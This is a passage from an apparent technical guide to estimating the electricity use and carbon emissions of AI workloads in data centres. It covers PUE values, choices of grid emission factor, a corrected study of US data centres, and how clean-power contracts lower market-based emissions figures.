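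Operators in the European Union now report PUE to a central database, which doesn't rely on volunteers as a survey does. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analysed the first round, for 2024. eu-LISA gives the average as 1.36, with most sites between 1.1 and 2.0. This average matches Uptime's weighted figure by coincidence, since Uptime's sites are worldwide. The first round also had data quality problems, and its analysts recommended reviewing any value below 1.05 or above 2.5 because the operator may have miscalculated it.

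The big cloud companies report much lower values. Llopis-Garcia lists the latest fleet averages as about 1.09 for Google, 1.14 for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 1.17 for Microsoft. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimates data-centre energy use for the US government, put the 2023 value for hyperscale sites (the very large ones run by such companies) at about 1.22. The top of its projected range for 2024 was 1.45.

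The 2026 white paper *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compares the twenty largest operators, thirteen of which publish both PUE and water use. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing and energy, and his co-authors wrote it with funding from AWS. AWS used the least water per unit of computing and Meta the second least, but Meta had the best combination of water use and PUE, so its PUE must be lower than that of AWS.

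| Average | PUE | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime survey, 2026 | 1.52 | the average site, from 644 answers |
| Uptime survey, largest sites | 1.45 | the biggest data centre of each respondent |
| Uptime survey, by capacity | 1.36 | the average unit of capacity |
| EU reporting scheme, 2024 | 1.36 | European sites that reported |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2023 | about 1.22 | hyperscale sites |
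| Microsoft fleet | 1.17 | the company's data centres |
| AWS fleet | 1.14 | the company's data centres |
| Google fleet | about 1.09 | the company's data centres |

All of these rely on operators' own reports. eu-LISA considers the cloud companies' claims credible but notes that outsiders cannot verify them.

### Which average suits which workload

When a cloud company is known to have run the workload in its own buildings, its fleet-wide PUE is the best available choice. The three published values above are close enough that picking the wrong one changes the result by at most 7%.

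For a commercial model whose host is unknown, a PUE near 1.2 is reasonable, because most such models probably run in large modern sites but some run in rented space. Llopis-Garcia chose 1.20 for roughly these reasons, setting it above the fleet values to allow for work done outside hyperscale buildings. When nothing is known about the site, the capacity-weighted 1.36 is a better guess than 1.52, because a kilowatt-hour of computing is more likely to come from a large data centre than a small one.

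A PUE of 1.52 suits work on a company's own machines in an ordinary data centre, though it may be too low for a small server room. Dietrich and Donnellan found that only 37% of sites with less than 1 MW of demand had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 67% of those above 20 MW. PUE also varied by location, with 78% of the Chinese sites in their sample below 1.5 but only 27% of those in Latin America or in the Middle East and Africa.

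None of these averages describes a particular AI site. The survey mostly covers conventional data centres, and 76% of respondents have no rack that draws 30 kW or more. At Brookhaven, by contrast, five H100 nodes share a rack with a 70 kW supply. A fleet average mixes AI halls with buildings that serve email and video, and it may exclude models that run in rented space.

A new AI site may not have a better PUE than average. New buildings tend to be efficient, but Donnellan and colleagues expect development in subtropical and desert regions to slow the industry's progress on PUE over the next few years. Reporting a range, such as Llopis-Garcia's 1.09 to 1.45, is more honest than reporting a single value.

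### What moves PUE

Climate is the most obvious influence on PUE, because cool outside air can replace chillers. eu-LISA compared the weather in Strasbourg, where it has a data centre, with that of Toulouse, further south in France. Over five years, Strasbourg had 43% more potential for cooling with outside air and needed about a third less mechanical cooling. But good design can compensate for a hot climate. Dietrich and Donnellan found that some sites in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific had PUEs below 1.3.

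PUE depends on IT load because part of the overhead does not shrink when the servers are idle. For example, a building that needs a constant 100 kW for cooling and power conversion, plus 0.1 kW for every kilowatt of IT load, would have a PUE of 1.20 at 1,000 kW of IT load. At 300 kW, the overhead would still be 130 kW, and the PUE would be 1.43. A new AI site's PUE can therefore go from poor to good between its first and third years as the site fills up, with no change to the cooling.

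Older sites have higher PUEs on average. In North America and Europe, about two-thirds of sites up to ten years old have a PUE below 1.5, compared with roughly half of those aged 11 to 20 years. Worldwide, a third of sites over 20 years old are below 1.5. Backup equipment also adds losses, so a site built to survive any single failure will generally use more energy than a simpler one in the same region.

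Data centers can use less electricity for cooling by evaporating water, so a site that uses more water will often have a lower PUE. PUE does not measure water use.

Liquid cooling is the change that matters most for AI, and it affects both the numerator and the denominator of PUE. In an air-cooled server, fans blow air over the chips. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the H100 server has twelve fan modules behind its power meter, so their electricity counts as IT energy even though, strictly speaking, it is cooling. ISO/IEC also counts fans and pumps inside racks as IT equipment. Piping liquid to the chips removes most of the need for server fans, which reduces the IT energy in the denominator.

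### Why a lower PUE can go with more electricity

Because server fans sit in the denominator, an operator can lower a site's PUE by making them work harder. The numbers below are invented, in MWh, for the same computing in three buildings:

| | Server fans | Rest of IT | Cooling plant and losses | Facility energy | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | 100 | 900 | 200 | 1,200 | 1.20 |
| Warmer air, faster fans | 160 | 900 | 150 | 1,210 | 1.14 |
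| Liquid cooling | 10 | 900 | 200 | 1,110 | 1.22 |

In the second building, the operator lets the air get warmer, which saves 50 MWh on chillers but adds 60 MWh of fan energy. The PUE improves even though the building uses more electricity overall. The liquid-cooled building has the worst PUE of the three but uses the least electricity. In practice, liquid cooling usually saves energy in the cooling plant too, because the liquid can run warmer than air, and Donnellan and colleagues expect it to lower PUE in the long run. But PUE alone does not show how much energy the change saved.

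This also limits where the 1.50 multiplier for the rest of the server applies. The Brookhaven node was air-cooled, so the 1.50 includes its fans. Pairing that figure with the PUE of a liquid-cooled site counts some of the cooling twice. Latif and colleagues expected liquid cooling to let a node do the same work on less power, but left measuring this to later research.

PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use energy. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier twice for the same number of passes through the data, changing only the batch size, the number of images the chips process at each step. Raising it from 512 to 4,096 cut the training time from more than 26 hours to about five and the energy use from 123 kWh to 30 kWh. Even in a building with a PUE of 1.52, the large-batch run would need 46 kWh in total, compared with 134 kWh for the small-batch run in a building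 with a PUE of 1.09.

For reasons like these, Donnellan and colleagues recommend PUE for tracking one site over time or the overall trend in a large sample, and advise against using it to compare "only a few differing facilities". ISO/IEC forbids comparing different data centres by PUE, citing differences in weather, how heavily the servers are used and the amount of backup equipment. eu-LISA's summary of the standard nevertheless lists comparison between sites as something PUE allows.

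Despite the ban, PUE can still be used in a carbon estimate, where its only role is to convert a site's IT energy into its total electricity. The conversion is correct whatever the weather or the age of the building, provided that the IT energy is measured at the same point as in the PUE. However, a lower PUE is not evidence that one AI service emits less than another.

### The 1,000 MWh example at four PUE values

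The table applies the four main candidate PUE values to the invented workload, keeping the emission factor at 370 grams per kilowatt-hour. The last column shows the result if the 1,000 MWh was measured at the chips during a training run, so that the IT energy is actually 1,500 MWh.

| PUE | Whose value | Facility energy | Emissions | Emissions if the 1,000 MWh covers only the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
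| 1.09 | Google's fleet | 1,090 MWh | 403 t | 605 t |
| 1.20 | Llopis-Garcia's choice | 1,200 MWh | 444 t | 666 t |
| 1.36 | Uptime survey, by capacity | 1,360 MWh | 503 t | 755 t |
| 1.52 | Uptime survey, average site | 1,520 MWh | 562 t | 844 t |

If the 1,000 MWh was instead measured at the utility meter, no PUE should be applied and the total is 370 tonnes. Mistaking chip energy for IT energy omits a third of the emissions in every row. Switching from the plain survey average PUE to the capacity-weighted one, a choice most papers would make in a footnote, lowers the total by 59 tonnes.

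## Choosing a grid emission factor

With a PUE of 1.20, the example's 1,000 MWh of IT energy becomes 1,200 MWh of facility energy. The last step is to multiply that by an emission factor, which varies far more than PUE, the other input an estimator usually has to look up. The table keeps facility energy at 1,200 MWh and changes only the area whose average emission factor is used.

| Area | Average emission factor | Emissions from 1,200 MWh |
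|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 26.5 g/kWh | 32 t |
| Canada | 174 g/kWh | 209 t |
| United States | 350 to 393 g/kWh | 420 to 472 t |
| World | 483 g/kWh | 580 t |

The last total is 18 times the first. By comparison, going from Google's PUE to the survey average raised the total by 39%.

Choosing an emission factor means choosing which power plants to count, which of their emissions to include, and what period to cover. Published factors differ on all three, often without a note, so the table gives a range for the United States.

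### Area

Canada's average emission factor fits few of its data centres because provincial grids differ widely. Quebec gets almost all its electricity from hydropower, while Alberta relies mostly on gas. For a data centre in Montreal, the national factor gives 209 tonnes and the Quebec factor gives 32. The national factor is too low for Alberta. A national average is reasonable when the estimator knows only which country the data centre is in.

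The best grid emission factor is usually the one for the area in which one operator balances supply and demand, because a data centre's load changes generation somewhere inside that area. A smaller area is not always better, because electricity crosses borders.

For the United States, the usual source is eGRID, the EPA's database of power plant output and emissions. It gives average emission factors for the whole country, each state, some two dozen subregions defined by the EPA, and balancing authorities, the organisations that match generation to demand within a territory.

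This choice matters most in Virginia. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) located 403 very large American data centres, including 142 in Virginia that use about 21 TWh a year. PJM is the balancing authority for most of the state, and its territory runs from New Jersey to Chicago. But EPA's subregions group most of Virginia with the Carolinas, where other companies operate the grid.

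Guidi and colleagues take PJM's 2023 fuel mix from eGRID: 13.8% coal, 45.5% gas, 33.1% nuclear and 6.8% renewables, with a little oil and other fuel. At the Energy Information Administration's rates of 1,050 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal plants and 435 for gas plants, that mix emits about 343 grams per kilowatt-hour. Llopis-Garcia's factor for Amazon's Virginia region, worked back from the published results, is about 300.

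| Area used for a Virginia data centre | Emission factor | Emissions from 1,200 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| World | 483 g/kWh | 580 t |
| United States, eGRID | 350 g/kWh | 420 t |
| PJM, from its fuel mix | about 343 g/kWh | about 410 t |
| Amazon's Virginia region, Llopis-Garcia | about 300 g/kWh | about 360 t |

PJM's figure is close to the national one by coincidence. PJM covers a very large area, so a data centre near Chicago, where nuclear plants supply much of the power, gets the same factor as one in Virginia or Ohio.

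A state average would be lower than PJM's because it would count only the plants inside Virginia, which are mostly gas and nuclear. But Virginia imports a large share of its electricity, some of it from West Virginia coal plants that a state average would leave out. The subregion average is the conventional choice, since the GHG Protocol's guidance on purchased electricity lists eGRID's subregion rates among its examples. However, it counts plants in the Carolinas that PJM does not control and leaves out most of the plants that PJM does. The PJM average better describes the supply for a data centre in northern Virginia, and a company that uses the subregion average to follow convention should name it.

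The disagreement among the American figures for Virginia is about 15%, much less than the error from falling back on the world average.

Some factors also include data center overhead. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* puts the European average at 263 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. This measure, carbon usage effectiveness, already includes the building's cooling and losses, so the 1,000 MWh example comes to 263 tonnes without applying a PUE. Treating it as a grid factor and multiplying by a PUE of 1.20 would count the overhead twice and give 316 tonnes.

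### Year or hour

Most factors are annual averages, which suit the annual reports they were made for. *Towards Standardized Grid Emission Factors* (2023), for instance, starts with the example of a company that has to calculate its yearly emissions. But a grid's generation mix changes through the day, and a job that runs for a few hours uses only the mix available during those hours.

Suppose a grid generates 100 GWh in twelve sunny hours at 300 grams per kilowatt-hour and 150 GWh in the other twelve at 500 grams. Its daily average is 420 grams. The 1,200 MWh workload gets three different totals depending on when it runs:

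- At the grid's average factor, it emits 504 tonnes.
- Spread evenly over every hour, it emits 480 tonnes, because the dirtier hours produce more of the grid's electricity but take up no more of the clock.
- Confined to the sunny hours, it emits 360 tonnes.

A training run that lasts for weeks uses electricity almost evenly across the hours of the day, so an annual factor introduces little error. Hourly factors are worth using for short jobs and for jobs that can be moved.

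*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this for AI. Moving one training job between cloud regions changed its emissions by a factor of 3.7, while changing its start time made a difference of up to 8%. Both figures reflect the grids of that time, and the growth of solar power has since widened the gap between midday and evening emission rates in some places. The paper also used marginal emission rates, so its figures do not apply directly to estimates based on average rates. Its finding that location matters more than start time has held up, and Newkirk and colleagues also treat location as the main determinant of a data centre's environmental footprint.

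Hourly emissions data are no longer hard to find. The IEA's *Real-time CO2 emissions from electricity* documents a tracker with hourly data for more than 60 countries, some divided into regions. For the United States, Singularity Energy's *Open Grid Emissions Initiative* publishes an open hourly dataset and the code that builds it. Hourly electricity readings are usually harder to get, and an hourly factor cannot be used without them.

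Even if the servers draw constant power, the building's total demand varies with the weather, because the cooling system works hardest on hot afternoons. Guidi and colleagues point out that an annual average doesn't capture this variation, which could raise or lower emissions depending on which power plants are running at those times. On a grid with plenty of solar power, a hot afternoon may be one of the cleaner parts of the day.

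### The data year

Emission factors go out of date faster than PUE values. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues used an American average of 433 grams per kilowatt-hour from the EPA. *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* used 373, also from the EPA, and eGRID's figure for 2023 is 348. All three count only carbon dioxide. Using the oldest figure for a recent workload overstates emissions by 24%, even though the agency and country are correct.

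The emission factor should come from the year in which the work ran, but that factor may not exist yet. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) shows that the agency first released the 2023 edition on 15 January 2025, more than a year after the data ended, then revised it two days later and again in June. Until the matching factor is released, an estimate has to use an older one, so it should state both the data year and the revision. The "2023" in "eGRID2023" is the data year. People often mistake it for the publication year, or label a factor with the year they downloaded it.

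Changing the factor retrospectively causes confusion. If a company applies a lower 2023 factor to a model it trained in 2020, the model's reported footprint falls although nothing about the training changed. Using the same factor is appropriate, however, when the purpose is to compare two workloads as computing tasks.

### Combustion-only or life-cycle

Even with the country and the year fixed, there are several American averages for 2023.

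| Series | Factor | What it covers | Emissions from 1,200 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGRID, carbon dioxide | 348 g/kWh | what power plants emit | 418 t |
| eGRID, CO2e | about 350 g/kWh | the same, with methane and nitrous oxide from burning fuel | 420 t |
| Energy Information Administration | 366 g/kWh | carbon dioxide divided by all generation | 439 t |
| Our World in Data, as Guidi and colleagues use it | about 370 g/kWh | the comparison figure in their preprint | 444 t |
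| Ember | 393 g/kWh | life-cycle emissions | 472 t |

The gap between the highest and lowest is 13%, or 54 tonnes for this workload. Most of it comes from the difference between combustion-only and life-cycle factors. A combustion-only factor covers the gases that leave the power plant's stack. A life-cycle factor also includes emissions from building the plants and from producing and moving the fuel, including methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. Ember, a think tank that compiles electricity statistics, uses life-cycle values.

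The gap between the two government figures has other causes. EPA's *eGRID2023 Technical Guide* (2025) describes adjustments for plants that burn biomass and for plants that sell heat as well as electricity. Because a plant that sells both burns fuel for two products, eGRID assigns only part of its emissions to the electricity. The Energy Information Administration's simple division has no comparable step, which probably accounts for some of the 18 grams, though the two agencies differ in other ways too.

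Choosing between a combustion-only and a life-cycle emission factor shifts the result by about a tenth on a grid that burns a lot of fuel, but can account for nearly the whole figure on a clean grid. Dams emit no carbon dioxide as they generate electricity, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 review put hydropower's median life-cycle emissions at 24 grams per kilowatt-hour. Quebec's 26.5 grams is therefore almost certainly a life-cycle figure. A combustion-only factor for the province would be close to zero and would reduce the example's 32 tonnes to almost nothing. Comparing that factor with a life-cycle factor for the United States would exaggerate a real difference.

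For company accounts, the GHG Protocol requires a combustion-only factor in Scope 2 and puts fuel supply in Scope 3. Ember's 393 includes fuel supply, so a company that uses it for Scope 2 and then reports fuel supply separately counts that part twice. Outside company accounts, a life-cycle factor covers more of the climate effect and is the fairer basis for comparing a gas-heavy grid with a hydro or nuclear one.

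### Grid losses

Wires and transformers lose some electricity between the power plant and the data centre, so plants have to generate more than the customer's meter records. eGRID reports this as a percentage called grid gross loss. To include it, the estimator divides consumption by one minus the loss:

electricity generated = facility energy ÷ (1 − loss)

If, for illustration, 5% of the electricity is lost between the plants and the meter, the plants must generate 1,263 MWh to deliver 1,200 MWh. At 350 grams per kWh, this raises the emissions estimate from 420 to 442 tonnes.

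eGRID's ordinary averages are emissions per unit generated, so they leave losses out. Some other series divide by electricity delivered and so include them already. Adding 5% to one of those counts the losses twice, and the only way to find out is to read the notes to the dataset. Under the GHG Protocol, a customer's share of grid losses belongs in Scope 3.

A national figure for grid losses is probably too high for a large data centre, because much of the loss occurs in the low-voltage lines that serve homes and small businesses, while big sites often connect directly to the high-voltage network. The correction for losses is small and uncertain, so it matters less than the choice of area and is better reported on a separate line than included in the emission factor.

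### Average or marginal

All the factors so far are averages, which suit a company that wants to know its share of the grid's emissions. A company deciding whether to build a data centre, or when to run a job, wants to know how much its decision will change emissions. It needs a marginal factor, which is the emissions caused by one additional unit of demand.

Average and marginal emission factors can differ widely on the same grid. Consider a hypothetical grid that gets 50 TWh a year from nuclear plants and 50 TWh from gas plants emitting 435 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its emissions are 21.75 million tonnes a year, or about 218 grams per kilowatt-hour on average. If a new customer draws 1,200 MWh while the nuclear plants are already running at full power, the gas plants supply all of it. Emissions rise by 522 tonnes, but an estimate based on the average factor would be 261 tonnes.

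Average factors suit footprints because customers' reports then add up to what the plants emitted. If every customer on this grid instead reported at the marginal factor of 435 grams, their reports would total 43.5 million tonnes, twice the plants' emissions. There is also no reason to treat one long-standing customer rather than another as the "extra" one.

*Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates*, from WattTime, a nonprofit that tracks grid emissions, finds high marginal rates in Quebec, Norway, Sweden and the American Pacific Northwest. These are sometimes as high as in neighbouring areas that run on fossil fuels. Extra demand often cannot make the dams produce more electricity over the year, because rainfall limits the water in the reservoirs. If a data centre in Quebec uses more power, less is left to export, and a gas plant elsewhere may make up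 the difference. In that case, the example's 1,200 MWh would cause 522 tonnes of emissions, compared with 32 tonnes under the average factor.

A company that moves a training run to Quebec can truthfully report a small footprint, but the move may cut emissions by much less than the difference between the footprints at the two locations. Whether it cuts emissions at all depends on the grid the run left. If that grid would have burned coal to meet the load, the move still helps.

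In an example of a training run in Iowa, Newkirk and colleagues compare emission factors of 428 and 806 kilograms per megawatt-hour. A grid would emit at about the higher rate if coal plants supplied 60% of its power and gas plants the rest, which suggests that this factor describes the plants that respond to demand and leaves out the state's many wind farms. For the 1,200 MWh workload, the two factors give 514 and 967 tonnes. Newkirk and colleagues report a gap of 15,300 tonnes for their own run. At those factors, a gap that size requires about 40,500 MWh, more than thirty times the figure published for GPT-3, so the 15,300 tonnes is worth checking against the run's energy before quoting it. The ratio of the factors, 1.88, is safer to reuse.

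A practical weakness of marginal factors is that nobody can observe them. A model has to estimate which plants would have run without a particular customer, and different models give different results. EPA's eGRID "nonbaseload" rates, which leave out plants that run nearly all the time, are a rough substitute.

The time horizon also matters. A short-run marginal factor holds the set of power plants fixed, but a data centre that will operate for fifteen years can also lead to the construction of a new plant, such as a wind farm or a gas turbine. *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) proposes a long-run factor that includes this effect. The long-run factor is more relevant to siting decisions but depends more heavily on forecasts.

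Comparisons between published figures are misleading when one uses an average emission factor and the other a marginal one. For example, Dodge and colleagues' 3.7-fold difference between regions is based on marginal rates, while the 18-fold range at the start of this section is based on averages. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that the choice of region has become more important since 2022.

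### A published factor that failed a simple check

Guidi and colleagues applied the average method to a whole industry in a June 2026 preprint. They found that large American data centres run on electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, at 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour against 370.

The team started with 675 sites from Baxtel, a commercial data-centre directory. They matched addresses to building outlines, checked the buildings in satellite images and kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish. Baxtel listed the electrical capacity of 397 of these, and the team estimated the other six with a statistical model trained on the 397. They calculated each site's annual electricity use by multiplying its capacity by 8,760 hours and by a load coefficient, the average fraction of that capacity in use. Nobody outside the operators knows this fraction,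 so the team used four values from 0.48 to 0.70, with 0.58 as the central one.

The paper's central estimate of 82 TWh follows from its published numbers, with 403 sites averaging 39.9 MW of capacity and running at 0.58 of that capacity for a year. The capacity already includes cooling equipment, so the calculation rightly applies no PUE.

The method assigns each site to its balancing authority and divides its load among that area's power plants in proportion to their annual output. Multiplying each plant's share by its eGRID emission rate and adding the results gives the area's average factor. The method leaves out clean-power contracts. Estimated emissions across the four load values ranged from 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a central estimate of about 45 million.

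The preprint also gives the fuel mix behind these emissions, but the two are inconsistent. Coal supplied 15.2% of the electricity and gas 38.2%, while nearly half came from nuclear plants and renewables, which emit almost nothing as they generate. At 1,050 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and 435 for gas, the mix averages about 326 grams, or closer to 310 with slightly lower plant rates. To reach 545, the fossil plants would have to average more than 1,000 grams, roughly the rate of a coal plant, but gas plants supplied most of the fossil power.

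Individual states have the same problem. The preprint gives Oregon a factor of 440 grams, almost exactly that of a gas plant, although much of the region's electricity comes from dams.

The most likely cause is that the rates divide emissions only by the output of plants that burn fuel, which leaves out nuclear, wind and hydro and makes the figures much too high for the grid as a whole. In one passage, Guidi and colleagues call their PJM figure of 536 grams a "combustion" carbon intensity. Fuel-burning plants supply 60% of PJM's electricity, and 60% of 536 is 322, close to the 343 calculated from PJM's fuel mix. The same correction lowers the national figure from 545 to about 294. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the preprint does not describe its rates as fossil-only.

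*Nature Sustainability* published the study in November 2026 with very different emissions figures. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) gives the new total, and *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the new emission factors.

| | Preprint, June 2026 | Published version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
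| Electricity, central estimate | 82 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Share from fossil fuels | 54% | 54% |
| Carbon dioxide, central estimate | 45 Mt | 25.7 Mt |
| Range | 37 to 54 Mt | 21 to 31 Mt |
| Average emission factor | 545 g/kWh | 314 g/kWh |
| National average used for comparison | 370 g/kWh | 348 g/kWh |
| Demand in grids dirtier than the national average | about 90% | about a quarter |

The electricity and the fuel mix stayed the same, so the correction lies almost entirely in the emission factors. The new factor of 314 agrees with the fuel mix. The finding has reversed, and the data centres now come out about 10% cleaner than the national average. The comparison is also fairer because both figures now come from the same kind of rate, whereas the preprint compared its eGRID result with a number from Our World in Data.

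Neither Dominici's discussion of the results nor the EconoTimes report mentions the earlier figures or gives a reason for the change. The published numbers no longer contain the inconsistency, but the explanation for it is still an inference. Anyone who has cited the 545 grams, the 48% or the 45 million tonnes should replace them.

The data year had a much smaller effect. Guidi and colleagues reran the preprint's calculation with eGRID's 2022 data, which raised the total by 3%. Some regional rates changed more. PJM's rate was 10% higher in the 2022 data and the rate for the grid that covers much of the Midwest was 8% higher, so rates in other areas must have fallen.

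The remaining range of 21 to 31 million tonnes comes from not knowing how close to capacity the buildings ran. It does not overlap the preprint's range of 37 to 54 million, so changing the emission factor moved the estimate by more than the team's full allowance for uncertainty about electricity use.

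## Accounting for clean-power contracts

The grid averages in the previous section don't reflect companies' contracts for clean power. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have such contracts, and the GHG Protocol lets them use these purchases in place of the grid average when they calculate emissions from their electricity use. The same workload can therefore have two very different carbon figures, both valid under the protocol.

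David Patterson, a Google engineer who led the 2021 paper on training emissions, gives three factors for Google's 2023 electricity on the blog of SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group. The table applies these factors to the example's 1,200 MWh of facility energy.

| Method | Google's factor, 2023 | Emissions from 1,200 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 g/kWh | 439 t |
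| Hourly and local matching | 212 g/kWh | 254 t |
| Market-based | 135 g/kWh | 162 t |

The middle row is a stricter market-based calculation that counts clean power only if a plant on the same regional grid generated it in the hour when the data centre used electricity. Google's purchases take 231 grams off the location-based factor under the ordinary rules but only 154 under the stricter ones, so about a third of the reduction depends on clean power from another grid or another hour.

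### The two methods, step by step

The GHG Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance requires companies that operate where clean-power contracts are available to report the emissions from their purchased electricity twice, once by the location-based method and once by the market-based method.

A company calculates its location-based total by multiplying each site's annual electricity use by the local grid's average emission factor and adding the results, regardless of any clean-power contracts it has.

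For the market-based total, the company divides its electricity according to the evidence it holds about the source. For each part, it uses the first of these factors that is available:

1. the factor on an energy attribute certificate, which is zero for wind, solar and nuclear power
2. the factor in a contract with a particular power plant, in places that have no certificates
3. the electricity supplier's own published factor
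4. the residual mix, which is the grid average after removing the clean power that other customers have claimed
5. the ordinary grid average

Most of the large reductions come from certificates. A registry issues one for each MWh a clean plant generates, and the buyer "retires" it when claiming the power, so that nobody else can use it. The certificate should come from roughly the same period and the same market as the consumption, but a market can be very large. Patterson notes in the SIGARCH post that companies often match their annual demand with clean power generated far away on the same continent.

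A certificate is "bundled" if the buyer also buys the electricity, and "unbundled" if the buyer gets only the certificate. Bundled certificates often come through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output at a fixed price.

Many of these agreements are purely financial and deliver no electricity to the buyer. Suppose a technology company agrees a price of $40 per MWh with a new wind farm, which sells its power on the local market. When the market price is $30, the company pays the farm $10 per MWh. When it is $55, the farm pays the company $15. The farm has a predictable income, which helps it borrow the money to build, and the company gets the certificates. The company's data centre still draws power from its usual utility, possibly in another state.

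The residual mix prevents two customers from claiming the same clean power. For example, a hypothetical grid that generates 40 TWh a year from wind and 60 TWh from gas plants emitting 435 grams per kilowatt-hour would emit 26.1 million tonnes a year, an average of 261 grams per kilowatt-hour. If some customers hold certificates for 25 TWh of the wind, the other customers share the remaining 15 TWh of wind and all of the gas, so their residual mix is 348 grams. If they used the grid average instead, all customers' market-based reports would total 19.6 million tonnes, and 6.5 million tonnes would go unreported.

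Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) applies residual factors only in Europe and ordinary grid averages elsewhere. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also uses ordinary averages where no residual mix is available. In the schedules attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, Alphabet acknowledges that this may lead to double counting between customers outside Europe.

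### How a coal-heavy workload reaches zero

Suppose the example's 1,200 MWh of facility energy comes from the grid in West Virginia, whose emission factor Patterson puts at about 840 grams per kilowatt-hour in the SIGARCH post. The table shows what the operator can report after different purchases, assuming that the data centre draws the same power day and night, the solar farm generates all its power in eight hours of the day, and the grid's factor never changes.

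| Purchase | Location-based | Market-based, annual | Hourly and local matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,008 t | 1,008 t | 1,008 t |
| 1,200 MWh of certificates from wind on another grid | 1,008 t | 0 t | 1,008 t |
| 1,200 MWh from solar on the same grid | 1,008 t | 0 t | 672 t |
| 1,200 MWh from a nuclear plant on the same grid | 1,008 t | 0 t | 0 t |

The solar farm covers the data centre's demand for eight hours, or 400 MWh. The other 800 MWh comes from the grid at 840 grams, but the farm's midday surplus offsets it in the annual accounts. The wind certificates in the second row would give the same result whether they were unbundled or came from a power purchase agreement.

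For the year to June 2025, Microsoft reports 6.27 million tonnes of location-based emissions from purchased energy in North America, but 1,232 tonnes of market-based emissions. At the US average of 350 grams per kWh, the first figure corresponds to roughly 18 million MWh of electricity and the second to about 3,500 MWh.

### What the largest companies report

| Company | Period | Location-based Scope 2 | Market-based Scope 2 | Market-based as a share of location-based |
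|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | 15.15 Mt | 2.82 Mt | 19% |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.03 Mt | 2.71 Mt | 23% |
| Amazon | 2023 | 15.7 Mt | 2.8 Mt | 18% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 Mt | 0.0014 Mt | 0.02% |

Amazon's total includes its warehouses as well as its data centres, and the companies' figures cover different periods, so the table is better for comparing the two methods within a company than for ranking the companies.

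Patterson's SIGARCH post puts Alphabet's 2023 emissions at 9.3 million tonnes location-based and 3.4 million market-based. By 2025 the location-based total had risen by 63% and the market-based total had fallen by 17%. Dividing the 2025 totals by Alphabet's energy use of 44 million MWh, nearly all of it electricity, gives about 344 grams per kilowatt-hour location-based and 64 market-based. At those rates, 1,200 MWh corresponds to 413 tonnes location-based or 77 tonnes market-based.

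The company-wide figure of 64 grams also averages over large regional differences. According to the schedules with Ernst & Young's report, clean-power purchases reduced Alphabet's North American total by 93% but its Asia-Pacific total by only 16%. Asia-Pacific accounts for 15% of location-based emissions but two-thirds of market-based emissions. The average is therefore too high for a workload in North America and far too low for one in Asia-Pacific.

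Alphabet also reports that it obtained 100% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, but its market-based emissions were not zero. The percentage counts purchases worldwide and the renewable power already on local grids, whereas a certificate reduces market-based emissions only in its own market. This probably explains most of the remaining emissions. Similarly, Amazon's market-based emissions were 2.8 million tonnes in 2023, and Holder (2026) reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that its emissions rose again even as it matched its energy use.

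Microsoft's market-based total rose more than tenfold from 259,090 tonnes the previous year, while its location-based total rose 21%. The market-based total rose mainly because Microsoft stopped buying "spot" certificates in February 2025 and left them out of the whole year's accounts. It defines these as unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements and not through a utility. According to Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), Scope 2 rose from nearly 2% of the company's total emissions to 13%.

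That change explains much of the 25% jump in Microsoft's carbon footprint that newspapers reported in July 2026. Microsoft's GHG Protocol total rose by 4.4 million tonnes, of which Scope 2 accounted for 2.4 million. If its purchases had covered the same share of emissions as the year before, Scope 2 would have risen by only about 50,000 tonnes. The new total still reflects some certificates bought separately from the power, because Microsoft continues to count longer-term certificate contracts.

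Microsoft matched 34.5 million of its 37.0 million MWh with renewable purchases, which leaves 2.5 million MWh. If that remainder produced all 2.7 million tonnes of its Scope 2 emissions, the emission factor would be nearly 1,090 grams per kWh, higher than that of the average American coal plant. Some of the matched electricity therefore probably counts towards Microsoft's renewable target without reducing its Scope 2 emissions.

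Meta's market-based figure is close to zero. Its *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025) gives 5,967,348 tonnes location-based and 1,358 tonnes market-based for 2024. The *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2024) gives 5,141,350 and 1,658 tonnes for 2023, so the location-based total rose 16% while the market-based total fell.

*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's 2025 emissions were 21.7 million tonnes location-based and 11.9 million after contracts. These totals cover all three scopes, so they do not belong in the table. The article also reports that the footprint of Meta's electricity use grew by almost 38%. If that growth is location-based, Scope 2 emissions reached about 8.2 million tonnes.

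The utility Entergy is pursuing seven new gas-fired units with more than 5,200 MW of capacity to serve Meta's data centres in Louisiana, according to *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). If Meta buys enough certificates, it can report zero emissions for the electricity from those units under the market-based method.

### The same split for a single model

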